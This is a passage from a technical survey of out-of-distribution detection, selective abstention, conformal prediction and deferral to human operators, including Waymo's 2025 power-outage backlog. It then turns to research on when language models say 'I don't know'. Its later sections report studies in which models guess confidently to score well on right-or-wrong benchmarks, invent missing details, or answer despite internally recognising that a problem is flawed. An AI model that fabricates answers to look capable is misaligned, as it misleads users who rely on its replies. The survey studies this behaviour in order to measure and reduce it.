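A generative model estimates the probability density *p*(*x*) of its training inputs. Using low density to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that models trained on the photographs of CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs. For one restricted type of model, they showed that this would happen whatever parameter values training produced. They concluded that likelihoods alone cannot identify the training set or inputs like it, although other measures and modified training could still detect unfamiliar inputs.

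An unfamiliar input can have a higher probability density than every familiar one. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 training image independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is then highest for an image of all zeros, a uniform grey square that looks like none of the training images. The squares of a typical training image's numbers add up to about 3,072. For images from another source with half the standard deviation, the sum is about 768, so the logarithm of their density is higher by about (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152. A detector that used density to measure familiarity would therefore rate practically every image from that source as more familiar than the training images.

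A detector could flag suspiciously high densities as well as low ones. Li and colleagues reply that a typical input can be defined in several ways and that the choice can be arbitrary. They also argue that a better model of the training data need not be a better detector. In their example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Using the true density of the familiar inputs as the score gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives 0.92, the best possible value. The true density gives −3 and 3 the same score, although the unfamiliar source almost never produces −3. The detector needs the ratio of the two densities, but the training data can only be used to estimate the density of familiar inputs.

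### When no detector can succeed

The lack of examples of unfamiliar inputs also limits what any method can learn. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) proved several impossibility theorems about learning to detect such inputs. Under the paper's definition, detection is learnable if a single method gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable performance as the training set grows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions being considered.

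Training a detector only on familiar inputs fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose familiar sensor readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, unfamiliar readings all come from one of ten equal intervals in that range, and half the readings in use are unfamiliar. A detector given the interval could flag everything in it and be wrong only about the familiar readings there, which make up 5 per cent of all readings. A detector trained only on familiar readings has no information about which interval it is. If it flags a share *s* of the range, it wrongly flags a share *s* of the familiar readings and, averaged over the ten possible intervals, wrongly accepts a share 1 − *s* of the unfamiliar ones. Its average error is ½*s* + ½(1 − *s*), which is 50 per cent for any *s*, and training it on more familiar readings would not reduce that.

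Detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, a longer version of the work, that for standard fully connected networks, detection across all non-overlapping distributions is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs can lie arbitrarily close together without coinciding, so no finite sample determines the boundary. They also found conditions under which detection is learnable, including cases where unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, and concluded that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

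Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, they proved that detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from the familiar ones. The method accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training example and flags it otherwise. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly flags fewer and fewer familiar ones as the training set grows.

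The required training set can be enormous, though. If familiar inputs fill a square with sides of length 1 and τ is 0.1, each example covers an area of about 0.03, so covering the square takes at least 32 examples. Covering a ten-dimensional cube with the same side length takes at least 3.9 billion. Useful features usually vary in far fewer directions than they have dimensions, which may be why distance-based detectors work at all. Garov and Chaudhuri likewise suggest that practical methods succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties that the worst case lacks.

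### Do common scores measure unfamiliarity?

Li and colleagues argue that two signals used to detect unfamiliar inputs don't measure whether an input comes from another distribution. Features far from the training features show that the network has computed something unusual, and a low softmax probability shows that the choice of label is uncertain.

To demonstrate this for features, they trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network classified the three familiar classes with 95 per cent accuracy, but the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not rewarded the network for learning what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so the features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely.

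Even when a network's features distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, it may be unclear which ones a detector should use. On networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

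Scores based on logits fail when familiar images are ambiguous or when unfamiliar images are unambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so low confidence in a single label is justified. The AUROC for telling these photographs from images of new classes was only about 0.6. Conversely, networks trained on ImageNet were at least as confident on pictures of striped textures as on familiar photographs. Across 14 networks and several sets of unfamiliar images, logit-based scores had an average FPR95 of more than 60 per cent.

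Several remedies have helped less than their supporters hoped. Outlier exposure trains a network to be uncertain about a collection of unfamiliar images. In tests by Li and colleagues, it improved detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, and it reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. Adding a label for "anything else" worked only when the unfamiliar images used in training resembled those the network was given later. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. Larger networks trained on more data did better, but improved slowly on difficult cases.

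Li and colleagues' criticism of ensembles is less convincing. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks, and disagreement between them can warn that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement disappears as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. This happened in their experiment, but they tested only a single linear layer on top of fixed features. Flexible networks can keep disagreeing wherever the training data don't determine the answer. The delivery firm's two classifiers from earlier would give different answers for auto-rickshaws no matter how many cars and buses they were trained on.

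They also call some of the error "irreducible" because a linear classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar features could not remove it, but a non-linear classifier might have done better with the same features. A detector can also be useful without identifying the source of an input, if its user mainly wants to avoid wrong answers. In one of their experiments, a classifier of sentence pairs accepted over 95 per cent of the pairs from another dataset, SNLI. SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so accepting its pairs is not necessarily a mistake.

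### Near and far cases

Benchmarks distinguish near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, from far-OOD inputs, which do not. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the photographs of other objects in CIFAR-100 are near and handwritten digits are far. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used collection of such tests, reports that detectors often have a much higher AUROC on far-OOD inputs. On ImageNet, this difference is partly a result of how the two groups are chosen. ImageNet's categories are so diverse that near and far are hard to define by meaning, and according to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the split is based on how difficult the images are to detect.

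The table combines results from two papers. *OODD* (2025) tested the energy score and a score based on distance to the nearest training examples. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text. The CLIP rows cover single datasets rather than whole groups, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

| Score | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | FPR95 (%) |
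|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | ImageNet | Near group | 0.759 | 68.6 |
| Energy | ImageNet | Far group | 0.895 | 38.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | ImageNet | Near group | 0.711 | 70.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | ImageNet | Far group | 0.902 | 34.1 |
| CLIP-based | ImageNet | NINCO (near) | 0.842 | 60.9 |
| CLIP-based | ImageNet | Textures (far) | 0.967 | 18.2 |
| CLIP-based | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.918 | 37.3 |
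| CLIP-based | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits (far) | 1.000 | 0.0 |

The newer detector is clearly better, but it still accepts most of the difficult images in NINCO. CLIP's training data also probably included many of the "unfamiliar" categories, so its results may overstate how well it detects objects that were not in that data.

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, a detector with an AUROC of 0.759 is even less useful than that figure suggests. Suppose 100 images in 100,000 are unfamiliar and belong to ImageNet's near group. At the 95 per cent threshold, the energy score flags about 31 of them along with 4,995 familiar images, so only about one flagged image in 160 is unfamiliar. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm false alarms do.

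### Chow's rule

Work on classifiers that can decline to answer goes back to a 1957 study of character recognition by C. K. Chow. The rule that bears Chow's name follows from comparing two costs. Let a correct answer cost 0, an error 1 and an abstention *c*. If the most probable label is right with probability *p*, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p* and abstaining costs *c*. Answering is therefore at least as good when 1 − *p* ≤ *c*, which means

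*p* ≥ 1 − *c*

For *c* = 0.2, the system should answer when its confidence is at least 0.8. Suppose the delivery firm's classifier is well calibrated and classifies 1,000 photographs, 700 with a confidence of 0.95, 200 with 0.7 and 100 with 0.5. If it answers every time, its expected loss is 35 + 60 + 50 = 145. Under Chow's rule, it answers only for the 700 photographs with a confidence of 0.95, and its expected loss is 35 from errors plus 300 × 0.2 = 60 from abstentions, or 95. If it abstains every time, its loss is 200.

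The reward scheme that Kang and colleagues used (+1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining) leads to the same threshold. The expected reward for answering is *p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* exceeds 0.8.

The rule requires calibrated probabilities, but a network can be highly confident for no good reason on inputs far from its training data. An OOD score can help if the builder can convert it into a probability *q* that the input belongs to one of the known classes. Every available label is wrong for an input from a new class, so the chance of a right answer is *qp*, where *p* is now the chance of a right answer given that the input belongs to a known class. With *p* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.2, the system should answer only if *q* is at least 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84. Estimating *q* requires some idea of how common unfamiliar inputs are and what they look like, which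 familiar data alone do not provide.

### Risk and coverage

Often nobody knows *c*, so the builder chooses a threshold by comparing the trade-offs on a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among answered cases (the risk) against coverage. In the example, answering only the 700 most confident cases gives a coverage of 70 per cent and a risk of 5 per cent. Including the next 200 raises coverage to 90 per cent and risk to 95/900, or 10.6 per cent. At full coverage the risk is 14.5 per cent. If confidence is uninformative, the curve is flat and abstaining does not make the remaining answers more accurate.

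With enough held-back examples, a builder can find a threshold whose risk is very likely below a chosen limit, but the guarantee applies only to new cases from the same distribution. Suppose the firm expands to a city where 200 of every 1,000 vehicles are auto-rickshaws, and the classifier gives half of them a confidence of 0.95. It would answer 560 of the 800 familiar cases and 100 of the auto-rickshaws. About 28 of the familiar answers and all 100 auto-rickshaw answers would be wrong, so the risk would be 19 per cent, nearly four times the planned 5. Coverage would be 66 per cent, close enough to the usual 70 that the firm might not notice the change.

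### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one, with a guarantee that the set contains the right label at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90 per cent. The builder holds back some labelled examples and calculates an error score for each, such as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the right label. With 99 examples and a 90 per cent guarantee, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the set includes every label whose error score is no higher than the cut-off.

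If the cut-off is 0.7, the set contains every label whose probability is at least 0.3. A photograph with probabilities of 0.55 for "bus", 0.35 for "lorry", 0.08 for "car" and 0.02 for "motorcycle" gets the set {bus, lorry}. A system can abstain when the set contains more than one label or none.

The guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, though the sets will be larger. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the 99 others, its error score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, apart from ties. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set includes the right label. But the 90 per cent is an average over all inputs. The sets could include the right label for 95 per cent of buses and only 60 per cent of motorcycles, and sets with a single label may be wrong more than 10 per cent of the time.

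Under distribution shift, the new example's rank is no longer equally likely to take every value, and the guaranteed probability can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. If a fifth of the vehicles in the new city are auto-rickshaws and no prediction set contains the right label for them, the guarantee drops from 90 per cent to 0.8 × 90 = 72 per cent. When only the distribution of inputs has changed, a builder can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the kinds of held-back examples that are more common in the new data, but only if the new inputs have counterparts among those examples.

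### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to limit errors on a new distribution *Q* however much it differs from the training distribution *P*. The method, Rejectron, requires labelled examples from *P* and a batch of unlabelled inputs from *Q*. It trains an ordinary classifier *h*, then looks for another classifier in the same family that agrees with *h* on the training examples but disagrees on many of the new inputs. It rejects all inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

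Suppose the task is to learn a range of safe temperatures. In training, temperatures between 10 and 20 degrees were safe, and those at 5 and 30 were not. Classifiers that fit this data can place the lower limit anywhere between 5 and 10 degrees and the upper limit anywhere between 20 and 30. Rejectron would therefore reject new inputs that cluster in either gap and classify the rest.

The proof assumes that the true function *f* belongs to the family and stays the same after training, so *f* agrees with *h* on every training example. If *h* were still wrong on many of the accepted inputs, *f* would be a classifier that agrees with *h* in training and disagrees on many new inputs, so Rejectron would not have stopped. The method also never rejects a training example, which implies that it rejects few further inputs from *P*.

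With *n* examples from each distribution, a family of VC dimension *d* and an accepted failure probability δ, Goldwasser and colleagues define

ε\* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*)/*n*) + 8 ln(16/δ)/*n*

Rejectron then rejects at most a share ε\* of inputs from *P*, and gives wrong answers to at most 2ε\* of those from *Q*. For *d* = 10, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 examples of each kind, these limits are 10 and 20 per cent. With ten million of each, they are 1.2 and 2.3 per cent. Neural networks have much larger VC dimensions and would need far more data. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that the number of examples must grow in proportion to 1/ε², whereas learning without shift needs a number roughly proportional to 1/ε.

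The limit on rejections applies to *P* because no useful limit for *Q* is possible in general. If *Q* has nothing in common with *P*, rejecting everything may be the right response. The method also has to see the new inputs as a batch. A spammer who finds one image that *h* misclassifies can send it thousands of times. Each copy looks harmless by itself, but the sudden cluster reveals the attack. In a small experiment, a version of the method trained on lower-case letters answered accurately on a mixture of lower and upper case, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals.

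The main obstacle is computation. Rejectron must repeatedly find the classifier with the fewest errors on an artificial set of labels, which is NP-hard even for some very simple families of classifiers. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaces this step with an easier one, learning while avoiding nearly all false positives. It also shows that any method with the same guarantee must be able to learn in this way.

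That is still hard for conjunctions, which are rules such as "fever and cough and no vaccination". Conjunctions are easy to learn when the distribution of inputs doesn't shift. But an efficient method that learns them with this guarantee would also learn any rule that joins many conjunctions with "or", and finding an efficient method for such rules is a long-standing open problem. Recognising unfamiliar inputs can therefore cause a computational explosion of its own.

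### Rejecting a whole dataset

A less ambitious goal is to decide once, for a whole new dataset, whether a classifier is safe to use. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) require two things of a test that makes this decision. If the test accepts the new data, the classifier must have a low error rate on them. The test must also accept with high probability when the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, which rules out a test that always rejects.

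One of their methods calculates the average of each input variable in the new data, and of every product of up to *k* variables, and rejects the data if any of these averages differs noticeably from its value in training. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree *k* to the training examples and labels each new input by the polynomial's sign. The averages determine how far apart two such polynomials are on the new data, so a polynomial that fits the training data closely also fits the new data closely if polynomials of that degree can approximate the true function well from above and below. With 100 variables, the method compares 5,150 averages for *k* = 2 and about 4.6 million for *k* = 4.

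For halfspaces, classifiers that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, the researchers found efficient methods when the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a normal one. Other families, such as monotone functions, are much harder. A function of yes-or-no inputs is monotone if changing an input from no to yes never changes the output from yes to no. Known methods learn monotone functions of *d* inputs in roughly 2 to the power √*d* steps, but any method that also certifies its accuracy on new data needs time exponential in *d*. For 100 inputs, ignoring constants, learning alone takes about a thousand steps, and learning with certification takes about 10³⁰.

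The requirement to accept identical distributions is also weak, because a test can meet it and still reject data over a trivial difference. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) developed versions that tolerate small shifts. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran et al., 2025) extended the approach to neural networks, with a polynomial-time method for networks with one hidden layer when the training inputs meet certain conditions.

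Some such conditions are unavoidable. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proved that without assumptions about the training distribution, rejecting whole datasets is as hard as rejecting individual inputs. A test that rejects a dataset detects some difference between old and new inputs, and the paper's method amplifies many such small differences until it can separate individual inputs. The hardness results for Rejectron's task therefore also apply to rejecting whole datasets, even for halfspaces. For halfspaces, the problem becomes tractable if the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the new data, but somebody must be able to label them.

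### Handing cases to people

A system that abstains often hands the case to a person. People make mistakes too, so the penalty for abstaining varies from case to case. If the person is wrong with probability *e* and consulting them adds a penalty *t*, deferring is better when *e* + *t* is less than the system's own probability of error, 1 − *p*. With *p* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.02, the system should defer to someone who is wrong 5 per cent of the time but not to someone who is wrong 15 per cent of the time. Learning to defer means training a system to make this choice from examples of the right answers and people's answers. Training can then focus on the cases the classifier will keep.

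People can handle only a limited number of cases, though. Suppose one operator answers an average of 60 requests an hour. In the simplest queueing model, with requests arriving at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the average time until a request is settled is 1/(60 − λ) hours. That is two minutes at 30 requests an hour, ten minutes at 54 and an hour at 59. At 60 or more, the queue grows without limit. A fixed confidence threshold doesn't account for these delays. As the queue gets longer, *c* rises, and by Chow's rule the system should lower the threshold below which it asks for help. Staffing for ordinary days is also risky, because one unusual event can make many systems ask for help at once.

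Waymo's driverless taxis ran into this problem in San Francisco on Saturday, 20 December 2025, when nearly a third of the city lost power. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but may occasionally request a "confirmation check", presumably from remote staff, before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting so long for a response that they added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars freezing mid-ride and videos of several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo temporarily suspended the service and told its cars to pull over.

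The cars had a rule for dark traffic lights, so a dark light was in itself a familiar input. But it was unusual for so many lights to fail at once, amid gridlock and with police directing traffic by hand. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The company's account omits the number of requests, the number of staff and the waiting times, so it does not show how far demand exceeded capacity.

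The requests were also closely related, because one power failure explained thousands of dark signals. Waymo responded by starting to give its cars information about regional outages so that they can proceed more decisively. In terms of Chow's rule, this raises the confidence of many cars at once without using any staff time. It helps less with cars that are already stuck. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted in a commentary that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so someone may have to free them in a particular order, which may be difficult if remote assistance treats every car as a separate case.

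## Language models that say they cannot answer

A language model may answer "I don't know" in three different situations. The model may lack the information, as when someone asks for the birthday of a person and that date never appeared in its training text. The question may have no answer, as when someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. Or the answer may follow from the information given but require too much computation, as with finding the shortest round trip through thousands of randomly scattered stops.

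The user needs a different response in each case. A web search may find the birthday but cannot find the weight of somebody's dog, so the model should ask the user for the weight. For the round trip, the model can offer the best route it has found or call a solver. The reply "this has no answer" would be right for the dog's weight but wrong for the birthday and the route.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess therefore never scores less than an abstention and may score more. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this grading encourages hallucinations, which are plausible and confident falsehoods.

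Suppose a model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions and has a 10 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 400, it scores 600. If it guesses, it scores about 640 and gives about 360 wrong answers, so it ranks higher on a leaderboard.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and grading accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*). A model that is right with probability *p* then has an expected score of

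*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. (This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − *t*.) For *t* = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. Answering with 80 per cent confidence gives an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and answering with 70 per cent confidence gives 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. The guessing model above would score 640 − 3 × 360 = −440, while the abstaining one would keep its 600 points.

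Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might still score that answer below a fair one that contained fabrications.

The argument shows what a developer who wants high scores has reason to do, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from grading. Some of it has an earlier source, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. To show this, Kalai and colleagues use the model as a classifier that sorts statements into true and false. It counts a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements. If this classifier has an error rate of ε on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, the share of false statements in the model's own output is at least

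2ε − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces statements that it rates above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the training text. Training to predict text tends to make δ small.

A question about one person's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, at least 18 per cent of the model's responses about birthdays are wrong. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its output no longer resembles the training text, so δ is large. Later training can therefore remove errors that are unavoidable in the first stage.

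For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate after the first stage should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of all the birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which all appear many times.

### Error rates on factual questions

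Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, in the later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Every question has a recorded answer, so the test covers only missing knowledge. They also tried a check in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table gives percentages of all questions, calculated from the published scores.

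| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right with check | Wrong with check | Abstained with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check reduced errors by between 10 and 32 points and right answers by between 3 and 13 points. Every model does worse with the check when graded on accuracy alone, but better if the grading deducts more than about half a point for each error.

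Models also changed their behaviour when the prompt included the grading rule. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37 to 46 per cent when it was told to make its best guess, so it had been abstaining on some questions it could answer correctly. GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 under a rule that an error cancels out a right answer, when the prompt included that rule. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time. The models ran at their default settings, without any adjustment for cost, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking them.

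The website Live in the Future reports results for models released in 2026 on AA-Omniscience, another test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The rate was 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57 per cent of questions correctly, so it was wrong on about 37 per cent and abstained on 6 per cent. The figures are second-hand, but they differ widely for three models with nearly equal scores on a general index of ability. Their developers compete on much the same leaderboards, so right-or-wrong grading cannot be the only influence on how often a model guesses.

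### Questions without an answer

To test other reasons for abstaining, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions and tested 20 models. The questions that call for abstention fall into six groups:

- The answer is unknown to everyone, as with future events.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer has changed since the model's training.
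- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The question omits a necessary detail of the situation.
- The user's intention is unclear.

Out-of-date answers come from missing knowledge. Unknown answers are harder to classify, because an unsolved scientific question may have an answer that nobody has found. Most questions in the other four groups have no single right answer as asked. None of the groups covers answers that take too much computation to find.

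The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Models that were more accurate on answerable questions were not reliably better at abstaining.

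Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24 per cent on average, even on mathematics and science problems from which the researchers had deleted everything before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing details. Some gave a definite answer after a chain of thought that expressed doubt. Allowing longer chains raised accuracy but generally made abstention worse.

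The sample is small, with only two pairs of models, from 2024 and early 2025. A small language model judged which responses counted as abstentions. It was right on 88 per cent of a hand-labelled sample, but neither of the models that wrote that sample was a reasoning model, so the judge may be less accurate on reasoning models' responses. The result has some support from a separate experiment, in which the researchers followed one model through successive stages of training and found that reinforcement learning with checkable answers reduced abstention. Such training normally uses problems that have an answer, so "I don't know" never earns a reward.

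Web search can fill in missing knowledge, but it may also lead a model to answer a question that has no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, average accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent, while correct abstention on the unanswerable half fell from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent.

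Most of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8 to 27.5 per cent. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average. The researchers also found that o4-mini abstained slightly less with more reasoning effort, at 46.6 per cent on the lowest setting and 45.4 per cent on the highest. With about 600 unanswerable questions, that difference could easily be due to chance. Both results agree with AbstentionBench on the direction of the effect but suggest it is much smaller.

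### Recognising a flaw and answering anyway

A model may produce signs that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (August 2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues tested five reasoning models on mathematics problems with a deliberate flaw, such as a missing condition. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked sufficient information. R1-Distill-Llama-8B did so on 17 per cent of the problems, the lowest rate, and Qwen3-14B on 54 per cent, the highest.

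The failures took two forms. In some, the model made up the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem. In others, it ran out of tokens without reaching a conclusion. One problem was to find the value of (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 minus 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3), with the operation ⊗ left undefined. The model kept returning to the missing definition until it reached the 10,000-token limit.

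Liu and colleagues then interrupted the chains of thought at many points and asked the model for an immediate answer. In more than half of the runs that had ended without a conclusion, the model could abstain correctly when interrupted, and it could often give the right reason.

They also trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the numbers inside the network to tell solvable problems from flawed ones. The probe's accuracy rose as the chain of thought went on, and for most models it exceeded 80 per cent by the end, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

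The evidence is weaker than the word "knowingly" in the title suggests. The probe shows that the network's internal numbers differ between flawed and intact problems, but part of that difference may come from odd wording left by the alterations. The probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers. The interruptions are more convincing because they rely on the model's own output. Still, dozens of interruptions give a model many chances to output "I don't know", and asking it why a problem is unanswerable reveals that it is.

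Liu and colleagues monitored the probe during reasoning and steered the model towards abstaining when the probe signalled a flaw. Correct abstention rose from 17 to 61 per cent for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 54 to 78 per cent for Qwen3-14B, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by only 1 to 1.5 points. The smaller model also used less than half as many tokens on the flawed problems. Simply stopping the reasoning early raised the smaller model's abstention rate to only 36 per cent and lowered its accuracy by nearly 7 points.

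### Judging an answer before and after giving it

Kirichenko and colleagues credit Kadavath and colleagues with showing in 2022 that a suitable prompt can elicit a model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right, and that these estimates become better calibrated as models get larger. The SimpleQA experiment suggests that models are still far from well calibrated. Stating a penalty for errors requires a model to judge its chances before it commits to an answer, and all four models were too confident when the penalty was high. Comparing two finished answers worked better than stating a penalty.

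Agreement between answers can be misleading, because a model may repeat the same mistake from memory. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by deliberately making part of the question unfamiliar. Suppose a user asks who runs a well-known company and supplies documents that don't name the chief executive. The model may answer with a name it associates with the company. Twin Worlds consistently replaces the people, companies, places and dates in the question and documents with invented ones, asks again, and translates the new answer back into the original terms. If the model used the documents, the translated answer should match the original answer. A remembered name usually won't match, because the model has no associations with the invented company.

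The method makes three such versions and keeps the original answer if at least two of the translated answers agree with it. On a set of questions whose documents were insufficient or misleading, GPT-5.1 abstained on 5 per cent of them with an ordinary prompt and 70 per cent with Twin Worlds. On HotpotQA, where the model should usually answer, it still abstained on only 0.3 per cent of questions.

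Another method, which estimates whether the documents contain enough information, abstained about as often as Twin Worlds when the documents were insufficient. But it also abstained on half the questions in MIRAGE, an ordinary question-answering set, where Twin Worlds abstained on 0.5 per cent. Twin Worlds requires at least three more answers per question to be this selective.

Changing the names would not reveal an arithmetic mistake that the model makes whatever the company is called, because all the answers would agree. The method tests whether an answer comes from the documents, not whether the model can do the calculation.

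### Claims that no solution exists

Some problems, including some cases of matching people to jobs, give all the necessary information and still have no solution. A matching is "super stable" if no person and employer who aren't matched to each other would both find each other at least as good as their current match. Suppose there are two people and two employers with one job each, and everyone is indifferent between their options. However they are matched, each person and the other employer would find each other just as good as their current match, so no super-stable matching exists.

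*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, August 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B on such problems, and on questions whose answers depended on preferences missing from the input. Efficient algorithms can settle all of these tasks.

When preferences were missing, the models usually made an assumption. Asked to compare two bundles of goods when neither was clearly better, all four almost always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even if it contained only that item and the other contained 20. Most responses did not mention the assumption. Adding an explicit option such as "there is not enough information to decide" made the models report missing information more often, but it also led Claude to choose that option when the information given determined the answer.

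The prompt mattered just as much when the models had to judge whether a solution existed. With an explicit option to declare that there was none, they recognised more of the unsolvable problems but also wrongly declared more solvable ones unsolvable. When they had to pick a solution from a list instead, they tended towards the opposite error. They chose "none of the above" too rarely when the list contained no valid solution, and no model chose it when the list contained one. A model's claim that a problem has no solution may therefore depend more on the format of the question than on the problem.

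GPT-5.2 recognised unsolvable problems well when there were ten participants, apparently by trying nearly every arrangement and using rules of thumb. This was no longer feasible with 30 participants, and its performance fell to the level of the other models.

Hosseini and colleagues also told two of the models what was wrong with their answers and let them try again. This helped little on matching problems, where the models had tended to declare at once that no solution existed, so there was often no proposed matching to give feedback on.

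### Training models to abstain

Refusal tuning trains a model on examples in which "I don't know" is the right response. The model may learn which kinds of question to answer this way without getting better at judging its own answers. Ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also has uneven effects. In one model that Kirichenko and colleagues followed, it increased abstention overall, but not on questions that left out necessary context.

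Reinforcement learning can instead reward calibrated confidence. The model states a probability *q* that its answer is right, and the reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

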